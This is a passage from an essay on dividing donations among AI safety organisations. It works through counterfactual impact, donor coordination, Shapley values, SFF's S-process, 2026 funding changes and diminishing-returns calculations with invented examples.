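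MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A gift of $10,000 doesn't use up the good opportunities available this year, so the donor gains little by spreading it over several years. Some opportunities also expire. US law caps what each person may give to a candidate in each election, so a donor who skips one election can't give double in the next.

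## Estimating what a grant changes when other donors may step in

If an organisation would have raised the same money from somebody else, a grant adds nothing to its work. The grant can still do good, because the donor who would have paid is now free to fund something different. A donor can estimate both effects in four steps:

1. Forecast the outcome if she gives nothing, allowing for the chance that others give.
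2. Forecast the outcome if she gives.
3. Subtract the first forecast from the second.
4. Add the value of whatever other donors fund with the money her grant has freed.

In the first step, a project that doesn't get the grant may still get the money from other donors. In the second step, as FutureSearch points out, a donor who asks how likely a project is to succeed given that she funds it will partly measure her own judgement, since she wouldn't have funded a project she expected to fail. Both forecasts should therefore start from the same beliefs about how good the project is.

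### When a grant only frees somebody else's money

Suppose a research group needs $100,000 and would do 10 units of good with it. If Alice doesn't pay, Bob certainly will. Bob's next choice is a policy group that would do 6 units of good with the same sum.

```
Alice gives:         research group (Alice) 10  +  policy group (Bob) 6  =  16
Alice doesn't give:  research group (Bob)   10                           =  10

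value of Alice's grant                                                   =   6
```

Alice chose the research group, but her grant in effect funds Bob's second choice. Whether she has made a mistake depends on what else she could do with $100,000. If her own second choice would do 5 units, she is right to fund the research group and let Bob fund his second choice. If it would do 8, she should fund it directly and leave the research group to Bob.

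Usually Alice can't be sure what Bob will do. If he is 70 per cent likely to step in, the counterfactual share at the research group is 0.3. Her grant is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 units once she includes the value of Bob's next choice. That is 0.72 of the 10 units it would be worth if Bob were certain not to step in, so she can use 0.72 as c_i in the formula. If she thinks Bob's next choice is worthless, c_i falls to 0.3. If she thinks that choice would do 5 units of harm, her grant is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 units, even though the research group is good.

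Bob's second choice may have had another backer, who then funds something else. The chain ends at a project that nobody would otherwise have funded. If all donors rank projects the same way, a gift to anything they would have funded is worth about as much as a gift to the first project they couldn't afford.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which one donor partly displaces another. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If it hadn't, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, which it now spends on something half as valuable. The foundation's spending is therefore worth $1 million − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000 of bed nets. Spending can also attract other donors. If the same $1 million leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would have spent on something half as valuable, the $1 million is worth $1 million + $400,000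 − $200,000 = $1.2 million.

Other donors may also step in late. If a group would get the same money from somebody else six months later, the grant adds six months of work. That is a quarter of the group's work if transformative AI arrives after two years, but a twentieth if it arrives after ten. The formula uses the same counterfactual share, c_i, for every timeline, so in this case a donor should enter six months of work as the payoff in each timeline and set c_i to 1.

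### FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 proposals

In August 2026 FutureSearch applied the first three steps to 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July. Its AI forecaster estimated the chance of a single outcome for each proposal by the end of 2028 if the proposal received none, part or all of the money it requested. Each outcome required a named outsider to take a costly, publicly documented action because of the organisation's new work. Passing citations and social media attention didn't count. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't fit this test, such as efforts to raise public awareness.

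The table shows eight of the proposals. The last two columns are calculated from the published forecasts.

| Organisation or project | Outcome | Full request | Chance without and with the grant | Gain in points | Points per $100,000 | Share of the final chance due to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1m | 39% → 70% | 31 | 3.1 | 44% |
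| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49m | 57% → 83% | 26 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Token taxes | An official government document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% → 62% | 21 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety organisations adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% → 33% | 11 | 7.6 | 33% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% → 26% | 10 | 20 | 38% |
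| PauseAI US | Ten sitting members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% → 15% | 8 | 1.8 | 53% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% → 49% | 3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% → 81% | 3 | 1.8 | 4% |

ControlAI has the largest gain of the 18 but ranks sixth by gain per dollar. AI Safety Camp is joint twelfth by gain but first per dollar, while Evitable falls from second to thirteenth. For less than the $1 million that ControlAI asked for, a donor could meet the full requests of AI Safety Camp, Understanding Trust, Token taxes and one other research project. Those four gains total 55 points, compared with 31 for ControlAI.

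But points for a camp's research outputs can't sensibly be added to points for a cited tax memo. The camp gains about 6.5 times as many points per dollar as ControlAI, so it is the better buy only if 250 parliamentary signatures are worth less than 6.5 times as much as two adopted camp outputs. A donor who thinks public commitments by politicians are the most likely route to regulation might value the signatures a hundred times as highly as the outputs, whereas one who thinks such statements change nothing would choose the camp. Ranking by total gain requires the same judgement and also leaves out the price.

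The estimated effect of a grant also depends on the choice of threshold. If a campaign would reach 240 signatures without a grant and 260 with it, the grant adds 20 signatures whichever threshold is used, but its estimated effect is large with a threshold of 250 and very small with a threshold of 100.

Comparisons within one organisation avoid these problems, because the forecasts use the same outcome measure at every level of funding. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, and the remaining $750,000 adds 16, or about 2 per $100,000. If the forecasts are right, a donor can get nearly half of the effect for a quarter of the money.

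A small gain can mean that other donors would pay, or that the organisation would probably reach the outcome with the money and work it already has. The grant frees other donors' money only in the first case, and the published probabilities don't separate the two. They also leave out the fourth step, so they don't count the value of what displaced donors fund instead.

The person who published the forecasts works for FutureSearch, which makes the forecasting tool. The deadline is more than two years away, so nobody can yet check how accurate the forecasts are. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal, but FutureSearch cautions that the tool spends little effort on warning signs that barely change the probability, even when they should matter to a donor. A 3-point gain is probably smaller than the tool's error, so the figures for Timaeus and Tarbell are best read as showing little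 effect.

### When each donor waits for the other

So far Bob's plans have been fixed, but in practice he may be waiting to see what Alice does. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap but would rather the other did it. If either learns that the other plans to fill the gap, they have a reason to give elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

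An example with invented payoffs shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the charity needs $1 million and both donors think it would do 10 units of good. Each donor has $1 million and a second choice that they value at 6 units and the other donor values at zero. If both offer to fund the charity, each gives it $500,000 and spends the remaining $500,000 on their second choice. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

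| | Bob offers to pay | Bob holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice offers to pay | 13, 13 | 10, 16 |
| Alice holds out | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

Each donor does best by holding out while the other pays, but if both hold out, the charity gets nothing and each donor ends up with 6 units. If the donors don't communicate, the stable outcome in which both behave alike is that each offers to pay with a probability of four in seven. The charity then goes unfunded 18 per cent of the time, and each donor can expect 11.7 units, compared with 13 from an honest split.

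The conflict exists because the donors disagree about second choices. If both valued the same second project at 6, one could pay for the charity and the other for that project, and each would get 16. Michelle Hutchinson similarly suggested, in reply to GiveWell, that one donor should fill the gap and the two should then pool their information and look for the next best option together.

GiveWell faced this problem with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2014 Good Ventures was giving slightly more to GiveWell's top charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could have waited until the end of the giving season and topped each charity up to its target. Any individual's gift to a charity would then have reduced Good Ventures' grant to that charity by the same amount, so the gift would in effect have supported GiveWell's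 overall allocation, whichever charity the donor chose. Good Ventures instead fixed and announced its grants before the season began. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and planned to publish a notice only when a charity was sure to raise as much as it could absorb.

Budolfson and Spears, in a book chapter on philanthropy, give a formula that explains what was at stake:

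```
good done per dollar donated

   =   change in good done     ×   change in activity   ×   change in budget
       per change in activity      per change in            per dollar
                                   budget                   donated
```

They warn that one of these factors, particularly the last, may be a "hidden zero". Charity rankings focus on the first two. If a large donor tops a charity up to a fixed target, the last factor is zero for everyone else, however effective the charity is. A small donor then funds whatever the large donor does with the money it saves, as Alice did with Bob.

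The last factor can also lie between zero and one. In 2014 a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to get as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell took full account of the planned gift, it would steer other donors away and SCI would raise $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the last minute, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. The $1 million gift therefore raised SCI's budget by $500,000, and the other half went, in effect, to charities that GiveWell preferred.

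For larger sums, GiveWell later proposed that Good Ventures pay a "fair share" of 50 per cent of what GiveWell's top charities could use. It proposed a split because a promise to pay for everything might lead other donors to withdraw and support their own second choices. Hoffman, in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3*, replies that this makes sense only under very pessimistic assumptions about donors' ability to cooperate, and that nobody seems to have seriously tested those assumptions. Hoffman also thinks the most intuitive division would have Good Ventures pay substantially more than half. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* adds that planning for other donors to defect before any of them has done so is needlessly adversarial. Karnofsky (2016), in *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali*, explored with an economist a compromise in which donors would split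 some costs and let their gifts offset one another on the rest.

How much a small donor's gift adds to an organisation's budget depends heavily on the main funder's policy. If the main funder pays half of the budget and never more, a gift towards the other half adds its full amount unless another small donor would have given it. If the main funder tops the budget up to a target, the same gift adds nothing. A donor can ask the organisation which policy its main funder follows.

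### Shapley values

Some grants work only if several donors take part, and then subtraction gives each of them credit for the whole result. Sempere argues for using the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, instead. It averages the difference a participant makes over every order in which the participants could have joined. For two donors, A and B, it is:

```
Shapley value of A  =  ½ · [v(A) − v(nobody)]  +  ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)]
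```

Here v is the value achieved when only the donors in brackets take part. Suppose a project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Neither can fund it alone, so v(A) and v(B) are zero, and each donor's Shapley value is half of 15, or 7.5. If each donor instead subtracted the good done without them from the good done with them, each would claim all 15 units, and their claims would total 30.

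In Sempere's example, each donor could instead pay for a separate $1,000 project that achieves 10 units. If each donor counts all 15 units of the joint project as their own impact, they might both choose it and achieve 15 units in total. If each counts only their Shapley value of 7.5 units, they choose the separate projects and achieve 20.

Subtracting what would have happened anyway can also give too little credit. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented calculus, and vice versa, so this method gives neither of them any credit. Shapley values give them half each. Shapley values always add up to the total, treat equivalent participants equally and don't depend on who came first. Sempere offers an informal proof that if every donor maximises Shapley value per dollar, together they do the most good they can with their combined budgets.

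A donor who chooses the grant with the largest share of credit can do less good. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a separate project. Her Shapley values are still 7.5 and 10, so if she followed them she would choose the separate project and the world would lose 5 units. In another example, filling a $5,000 gap would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 per cent certain to fill it. Filling a second gap would save one life, and nobody else will fill it. A simple Shapley calculation gives 1.5 lives for the first and one for the second, but a gift to the first saves only 0.003 lives in expectation, ignoring what the displaced donor does next.

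Sempere could reply that a donor should treat Bob's payment as fixed. That works, but when only Alice's decision is left open, her Shapley value equals the result of the subtraction.

Subtraction also causes fewer problems in Sempere's example than it first seems to. If Bob is funding his separate project, Alice's $1,000 buys nothing at the joint project, so she has no reason to switch. If Bob is committed to the joint project, she is right to join him. They get 15 units instead of 20 only if both start on the joint project and never discuss it.

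Shapley values also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state government that vaccinates people and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people, at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each. A donor comparing two AI safety organisations could reverse their ranking by counting a university as several departments instead of one participant.

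Donors should therefore use subtraction to choose grants. Shapley values are more useful before anyone has paid, when donors are negotiating how to share a cost. For example, Alice and Bob have identical positions in their game, so the Shapley values support an equal split.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) coordinates several funders and advisers through a procedure called the S-process. According to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, each adviser, or "recommender", draws a curve for every applicant showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. Recommenders discuss their curves with one another and then adjust them. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to show how much of their money they want each one to direct. A simulation then calculates who would fund what.

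The curves let the simulation calculate displacement directly. Suppose a recommender directs $150,000 and considers two applicants, X and Y. The first dollar to X is worth 10 units, falling steadily to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to Y is worth 6, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. The best division makes the next dollar equally valuable at both:

```
10 − 10x/200  =  6 − 6y/300      with  x + y = 150   (thousands of dollars)

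x = 100,  y = 50,  and the next dollar is worth 5 units at either
```

Suppose an outside donor gives X $100,000 first. The recommender responds by giving X only about $29,000 and Y about $121,000. The outside gift has raised X's total from $100,000 to $129,000, a counterfactual share of 0.29, and the other $71,000 has in effect gone to Y. By the recommender's estimates, each dollar of the outside gift added about 4.3 units on average. A donor who looked only at X's curve would have expected 7.5, the average value per dollar of X's first $100,000.

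This example has one recommender, whereas the S-process has several, who may disagree. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over applicants that everybody finds acceptable. One strong supporter can therefore be enough, so a donor who hears that most recommenders were lukewarm can't assume that SFF will reject the application. Funders can also depart from the results of the process.

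Lightcone Commons uses the same process. When several of its funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. If one of two funders has three times the other's budget, it pays three quarters of the cost, and neither gains by waiting for the other.

### The cost of always funding the gap

Zvi's objection to thinking only on the margin applies to a donor who calculates displacement this carefully. Zvi, who has been an SFF recommender three times, calls it "defecting" to insist on being a "funder of last resort".

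Suppose two identical organisations each have a project worth 10 units, a project worth 4, and enough secure money for one of them. The first pays for its 10-unit project and asks donors to fund the other. The second pays for its 4-unit project and tells donors that the 10-unit one will close without them. A donor who looks only at what the next dollar would fund sees 4 units at the first organisation and 10 at the second, and so rewards the second.

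Nothing in the four steps prevents this, because the second organisation's forecast may be accurate. A donor can reduce the problem by looking at an organisation's whole budget and asking what it would do with its secure money if the appeal failed. If it would move that money to its best project, it is in effect asking the donor to fund a weaker one. Zvi goes further, recommending that donors give some funding for good work already done and not worry much about modest overfunding, since it relieves organisations of constant fundraising.

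The opportunities that other funders leave unfunded are also worse than average, which is one reason Zvi favours local knowledge. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a large funder supports 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Only one in five of the proposals it leaves unfunded is good. A proposal the funder never saw still has a one in two chance of being good. So a high counterfactual share is encouraging when a donor knows that other funders overlooked the project or have rules against it, but a reason for caution when they examined it and declined.

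In SFF's 2025 round, Zvi gave low priority to training programmes, partly because he expected other recommenders to support them. He acknowledged that money from AI company staff might soon make training people more valuable.

### How 2026 changed what happens without a grant

That money has since grown. In January Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion for each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, which made their 80 per cent pledges worth roughly $21 billion. In March Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, using Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised another $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. If the co-founders' percentage stakes shrank only because of the new shares, their pledges were then worth about $90 billion on paper, more than four times the January figure.

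A pledge doesn't guarantee a grant, and the shares could lose value before anybody sells them. But the pledges already affect what other funders do. Coefficient Giving cites the expected new money as one reason to expand organisations now, so that they can use it well when it comes. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years.

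The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, no longer accepts applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. By comparison, the 226 public grants from Coefficient that Manifund counted for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million.

The outgoing managers decided to send up to three quarters of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons and to give the rest as a seed grant to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The seed grant is about $1 million, according to EA Funds, enough for about 23 grants of the old fund's average size. The new fund was still raising money when it launched. It expects to make few grants above $300,000 because institutional funders already serve established organisations well.

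Donors who prefer to delegate also have fewer vetted options for now. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that both funds it relied on for catastrophic risks are closing, including Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators about being assessed in 2026, but only one was ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It will hold at least part of the money that the Risks and Resilience Fund receives from October onward until it completes new evaluations in early 2027. Someone who gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund now for AI safety may therefore be adding to a reserve.

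### Which organisations would probably get the money anyway

Established technical groups with a large grant from Coefficient probably have the lowest counterfactual shares. A $50,000 gift to Redwood or Epoch adds to tens of millions from Coefficient, which is encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more. Timaeus, whose forecast barely changed with funding, probably belongs in this group too now that it has merged with Resolution, which Coefficient backs.

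Groups that Anthropic's staff are likely to support may soon be in the same position. Transformer expects these to include organisations that do alignment research, run tests relevant to Anthropic's safety policy or write practical governance frameworks. METR runs such tests but refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and says its limits are much tighter in practice. A donor with no ties to the industry can therefore change more at METR than at a similar group that accepts such money.

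According to Transformer, PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of the Anthropic money. FutureSearch's forecasts for PauseAI US and Evitable are also 8 and 26 points higher with a grant. Donors still shouldn't assume a counterfactual share near 1 for campaigners, because restricting AI is among Tallinn's priorities for SFF.

New projects that need less than about $150,000 probably have high shares too. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. EA Funds was raising money to make such grants, but the difference in average grant size supports its argument. Shares are lower for grants to individuals changing career, because several other funders have set up programmes for them since 2017.

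How much these differences matter depends on what the donor thinks of the other funders. My guess is that the counterfactual share is 0.1 for a well-backed laboratory and 0.7 for a new project. The table adds the value of the freed money, relative to spending it on the original organisation.

| Value of each freed dollar | Adjusted share, well-backed laboratory | Adjusted share, new project | Ratio |
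|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6: the other funder's next choice is fairly good, and it pays at once | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 0.37: the same choice, but two years later | 0.43 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0.1: the donor thinks little of the other funder's choices | 0.19 | 0.73 | 3.8 |
| 0: the freed money does no good | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.0 |

The second row uses Levin's weights and the investment return from the earlier example of a two-year reserve. It may be the most realistic row for money that would have come from Coefficient, since grantmakers are so scarce that freed money may go unspent until someone has time to grant it.

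A donor who broadly trusts Coefficient can therefore treat a low counterfactual share as a moderate disadvantage, and fund a well-backed laboratory if it is about twice as effective per dollar as the new project. For a donor who wants a ban on superintelligence and thinks Coefficient's grants do little to bring one about, the laboratory would have to be four to seven times as effective to justify funding it.

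## Computing the split, with a worked example

Once a donor has a score for each organisation, the split between them depends on how quickly returns diminish.

### Equal value for the next dollar

Suppose the next dollar would do 5 units of good at one organisation, and the last dollar promised to another would do 3. Moving that last dollar to the first organisation gains 2 units. As the donor keeps moving money, the next dollar does less good at the first organisation and more at the second, until it does equal good at both and moving more would not help. An organisation gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the next dollar elsewhere.

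*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* derives the same condition for policymakers dividing a fixed budget between several catastrophic risks. The result assumes that each extra dollar lowers a risk by less than the dollar before it, and that every risk is worth spending something on.

A large funder can apply the rule by setting a bar, meaning a minimum amount of good it expects from each dollar. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy did this in global health. The foundation converted health and income gains into one unit, estimated how much good its least effective dollar would do, and made only grants it expected to do more good per dollar than that. Otherwise it saved the money, and it lowered the bar if it kept failing to find good enough grants. The method depends on having a common unit. The essay leaves out the foundation's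 work on catastrophic risks, where there is no agreed unit.

The bar for funding has to fall when a budget grows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $19.86 million among roughly 80 organisations in its 2024 round (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The total for 2025 was $34.33 million (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). If the available projects had stayed the same and effect grew with the square root of spending, the next dollar would have done 24 per cent less good in 2025 than in 2024, or 42 per cent less on a logarithmic curve.

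### From scores to shares

Write k for an organisation's score, which is its counterfactual share times its weighted payoff. Suppose a grant of x does k · x^η units of good, where the exponent η lies between 0 and 1. A low η means that returns diminish quickly, and η = 0.5 is the square root. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, and the best split makes all the slopes equal to some common number λ:

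```
slope for organisation i     η · k_i · x_i^(η − 1)  =  λ

rearranged                   x_i^(1 − η)  =  η · k_i / λ

solved for x_i               x_i  =  (η / λ)^(1/(1 − η))  ·  k_i^(1/(1 − η))
```

The first factor in the last line is the same for every organisation, so each organisation's share of the budget is proportional to k^(1/(1−η)). For a logarithmic curve, where a grant of x does k · ln(x) units of good, the slope is k/x. Setting this equal to λ gives x = k/λ, so each share is proportional to k.

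An organisation with twice the score of another therefore gets twice as much money on the logarithmic curve, four times as much on the square-root curve and 1,024 times as much if η is 0.9. If η is 1, returns don't diminish and the organisation with the highest score gets everything.

Even with diminishing returns, one option can get almost all the money if its score is far enough above the others. The research group Rethink Priorities has built a tool that divides a budget between global health, animal welfare and existential risk. In one of its examples, payoffs can reach 250 billion units for existential risk and 20 million for the other two, and a donor who maximises expected value gives everything to existential risk. If two scores differed by the same factor of 12,500, then under the square-root curve the higher-scoring option would get $156 million for every dollar that went to the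 other. A donor's scores for AI safety organisations rarely differ by that much, so the curve has more influence on the split between them.

### Three invented organisations

The weights and multipliers in this example come from Greenblatt and Levin, with the two middle periods merged. All the other numbers are invented. A donor has $1 million to divide between three organisations that have no other secure funding. A is a model-testing group, B is a policy institute and C is a training programme. The payoffs measure how much each organisation contributes to decisions made in each period.

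| | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model testing | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B: policy institute | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| C: training programme | 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Share of decision importance | 15% | 45% | 40% | |
| Leverage multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | |

First, the donor ignores leverage and multiplies each payoff by the importance of its period:

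```
A    0.15 × 10  +  0.45 × 5  +  0.40 × 2    =   1.50 + 2.25 + 0.80   =   4.55
B    0.15 × 4   +  0.45 × 8  +  0.40 × 6    =   0.60 + 3.60 + 2.40   =   6.60
C    0.15 × 1   +  0.45 × 8  +  0.40 × 12   =   0.15 + 3.60 + 4.80   =   8.55
```

Including leverage changes the weights to 45, 45 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing by that total gives 43.5, 43.5 and 12.9 per cent:

```
A    0.435 × 10  +  0.435 × 5  +  0.129 × 2    =   4.35 + 2.18 + 0.26   =   6.79
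B    0.435 × 4   +  0.435 × 8  +  0.129 × 6    =   1.74 + 3.48 + 0.77   =   6.00
C    0.435 × 1   +  0.435 × 8  +  0.129 × 12   =   0.44 + 3.48 + 1.55   =   5.47
```

Leverage reverses the order, from C, B, A to A, B, C. Multiplying by the counterfactual shares then puts B first in both cases:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k without leverage | 4.55 × 0.5 = 2.28 | 6.60 × 0.8 = 5.28 | 8.55 × 0.6 = 5.13 |
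| k with leverage | 6.79 × 0.5 = 3.40 | 6.00 × 0.8 = 4.80 | 5.47 × 0.6 = 3.28 |

B comes first because it has the highest counterfactual share and does reasonably well in every period. Without leverage, its lead over C is 3 per cent, far smaller than the likely error in any of the inputs.

On the square-root curve, shares are proportional to k²:

```
without leverage    k²  =   5.18,  27.88,  26.32     total 59.37     9%,  47%,  44%
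with leverage       k²  =  11.53,  23.04,  10.76     total 45.33    25%,  51%,  24%
```

Without leverage, the donor gives about $87,000 to A, $470,000 to B and $443,000 to C. With leverage, the grants are about $254,000, $508,000 and $237,000. The training programme loses about $200,000, most of which goes to the testing group, and the policy institute's grant changes little.

The donor can also use the rule to check the arithmetic. The slope of k · √x is k / (2√x), with x in millions of dollars. For the split without leverage, the slope is 3.85 units per million at all three organisations. With an equal three-way split, the slope would be 1.97 at A and 4.57 at B, so the donor could gain by moving money from A to B.

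The counterfactual shares affect the result about as much as leverage does. If all three shares were equal, A, B and C would get 15, 32 and 53 per cent without leverage, and 41, 32 and 27 per cent with it. The largest grant would then go to C or A, depending on whether the donor counts leverage.

Discounting matters less. Suppose results lose 5 per cent of their value for each year of delay, the top of Cook and Corlouer's plausible range, and that the three periods are on average 1, 6 and 18 years away:

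```
discount factors          0.95^1 = 0.950     0.95^6 = 0.735     0.95^18 = 0.397
importance × discount     0.143              0.331              0.159              total 0.632
weights                   22.5%              52.3%              25.1%

k (no leverage)           A  2.69            B  5.28            C  4.46
split (square root)       A  13%             B  51%             C  36%
```

Even at this high rate, C loses only 8 points, compared with 20 from leverage.

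### The same example on other curves

The table repeats the calculation for other values of η. As η approaches zero, the exponent 1/(1−η) approaches 1, so the split approaches that of the logarithmic curve. The percentages are for A, B and C, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Curve | Exponent on k | Without leverage | With leverage | 5% discount, no leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
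| η near 0, or logarithmic | 1 | 18 / 42 / 40 | 30 / 42 / 29 | 22 / 42 / 36 |
| η = 0.3 | 1.43 | 13 / 44 / 42 | 28 / 46 / 27 | 18 / 46 / 36 |
| η = 0.5 | 2 | 9 / 47 / 44 | 25 / 51 / 24 | 13 / 51 / 36 |
| η = 0.9 | 10 | 0 / 57 / 43 | 3 / 95 / 2 | 0 / 84 / 16 |

B always gets the largest share, but its share with leverage ranges from 42 to 95 per cent. When returns diminish slowly, small differences in score become large differences in money. If B's counterfactual share were 0.75 instead of 0.8, C would have the higher score without leverage. That change would lower B's share of the money from 47 to 44 per cent at η = 0.5, and from 57 to 41 per cent at η = 0.9.

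A donor who is unsure about η loses less by assuming that returns diminish fairly quickly. With leverage, using the square-root split when η is 0.9 achieves 7 per cent less than the best possible result, while using the split for 0.9 when the square root is correct achieves 15 per cent less. Without leverage, the losses are about 3 and 4 per cent respectively.

### How fast returns diminish

For the exponents in Cook and Corlouer's model, Cook guesses 0.3 for research (90 per cent interval 0.1 to 0.6) and 0.2 for influence (0.1 to 0.5). He chose a low exponent for influence because such spending can take very different forms, from roughly $100,000 a year for one community builder to $100 million a year for investments in AI companies. He mentions citations and estimates of researchers' output as possible evidence for the research exponent, but doesn't derive the 0.3 from either.

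These exponents apply to the whole field's yearly spending, so they don't show how quickly returns diminish at one organisation. A field with more money has to fund weaker projects, but an organisation that doubles in size may be able to repeat what it already does well.

If exponents differ between organisations, the best split also depends on the size of the budget. For example, two organisations might each do the same good with one unit of money but have exponents of 0.3 and 0.2. A donor with one unit should give about 61% to the first organisation, and a donor with a hundred units should give it about 74%. Its share grows with the budget because its returns diminish more slowly.

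For individual organisations, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* gives each forecast at three funding levels, which is enough to fit an exponent. ControlAI's first $250,000 produces 15 of the 31 points that the full $1 million would produce:

```
(250,000 / 1,000,000)^η  =  15 / 31

η  =  ln(31/15) / ln(4)  =  0.726 / 1.386  =  0.52
```

The same calculation gives exponents of 0.51 for the GPAI Policy Lab and 0.67 for Transluce. AI Safety Camp's forecast rises in a straight line, so its exponent is 1, though only over $50,000.

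Two of the fitted exponents are close to 0.5, which would be a square root, but the fits are imprecise. Transluce's chance rises from 21 to 25 per cent with $500,000 and to 31 per cent with the full $1.96 million. If the middle figure were 24 instead of 25, its exponent would be 0.88, and if it were 26, it would be 0.51. The forecasts are uncertain by much more than one percentage point. When FutureSearch gave the same questions to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, its estimates of the chance without a grant were higher by 4 points for Transluce, 16 for ControlAI and 17 for the Policy Lab. The difference for ControlAI is about as large as the gain from its first $250,000, and the difference for the Policy Lab is about as large as the gain from its full grant.

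Returns may diminish more slowly for training programmes. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a blogger's survey of 50 readers with experience in AI alignment. The median respondent thought one more technical researcher from a programme like MATS was worth as much as giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker, which the blogger rounded to $100,000. Somebody at MATS replied that $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort. Another reader objected that the extra person would be worse than the typical graduate, since MATS would presumably admit the best applicants first.

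MATS replied that each mentor chooses fellows by different criteria, so applicants don't form a single ranking. The sixth cohort was larger than any earlier one and, according to mentors, more skilled. If the last person admitted were worth less than about 80 per cent of a typical one, the MATS respondent would have written "three to four times" instead. On a curve of the form k · x^η, the next dollar does η times as much good as the average dollar, so 80 per cent corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8. MATS has an interest in the answer, and a rise in skill from one cohort to the next may come from a better pool of applicants. Still, its argument about mentors is a plausible reason for an exponent well above Cook's 0.3, as long as good mentors are available.

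*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) finds that researchers with more money publish more papers, but that each extra dollar adds less and average citations soon level off. It recommends smaller grants to more people. So a grant that lets an organisation hire more researchers may be better than one that increases spending per researcher, although papers and citations don't measure safety.

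By contrast, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. This assumption isn't evidence against the 2016 result, and it is compatible with diminishing returns to money alone. The model keeps the number of researchers fixed, and when the total budget is free to grow, it increases by only about 15 per cent, a result the paper treats with caution. AI safety may be in a similar position while experienced staff are scarce.

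The share formula also gives a check on η. If a funder accepted grants half as good as its current worst one, it could give 2^(1/(1−η)) times as much. That factor is 2 for the logarithmic curve, 2.7 for an exponent of 0.3, 4 for the square root and about 1,000 for an exponent of 0.9. The thirteen main funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so an exponent of 0.9 would mean that the field could use nearly $2 trillion before the last dollar did only half as much good as it does now. That is hard to believe. An exponent between 0 and 0.5 is more realistic for the field as a whole, while 0.8 or 0.9 may be right for a modest expansion of one organisation.

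### Small donors and large donors

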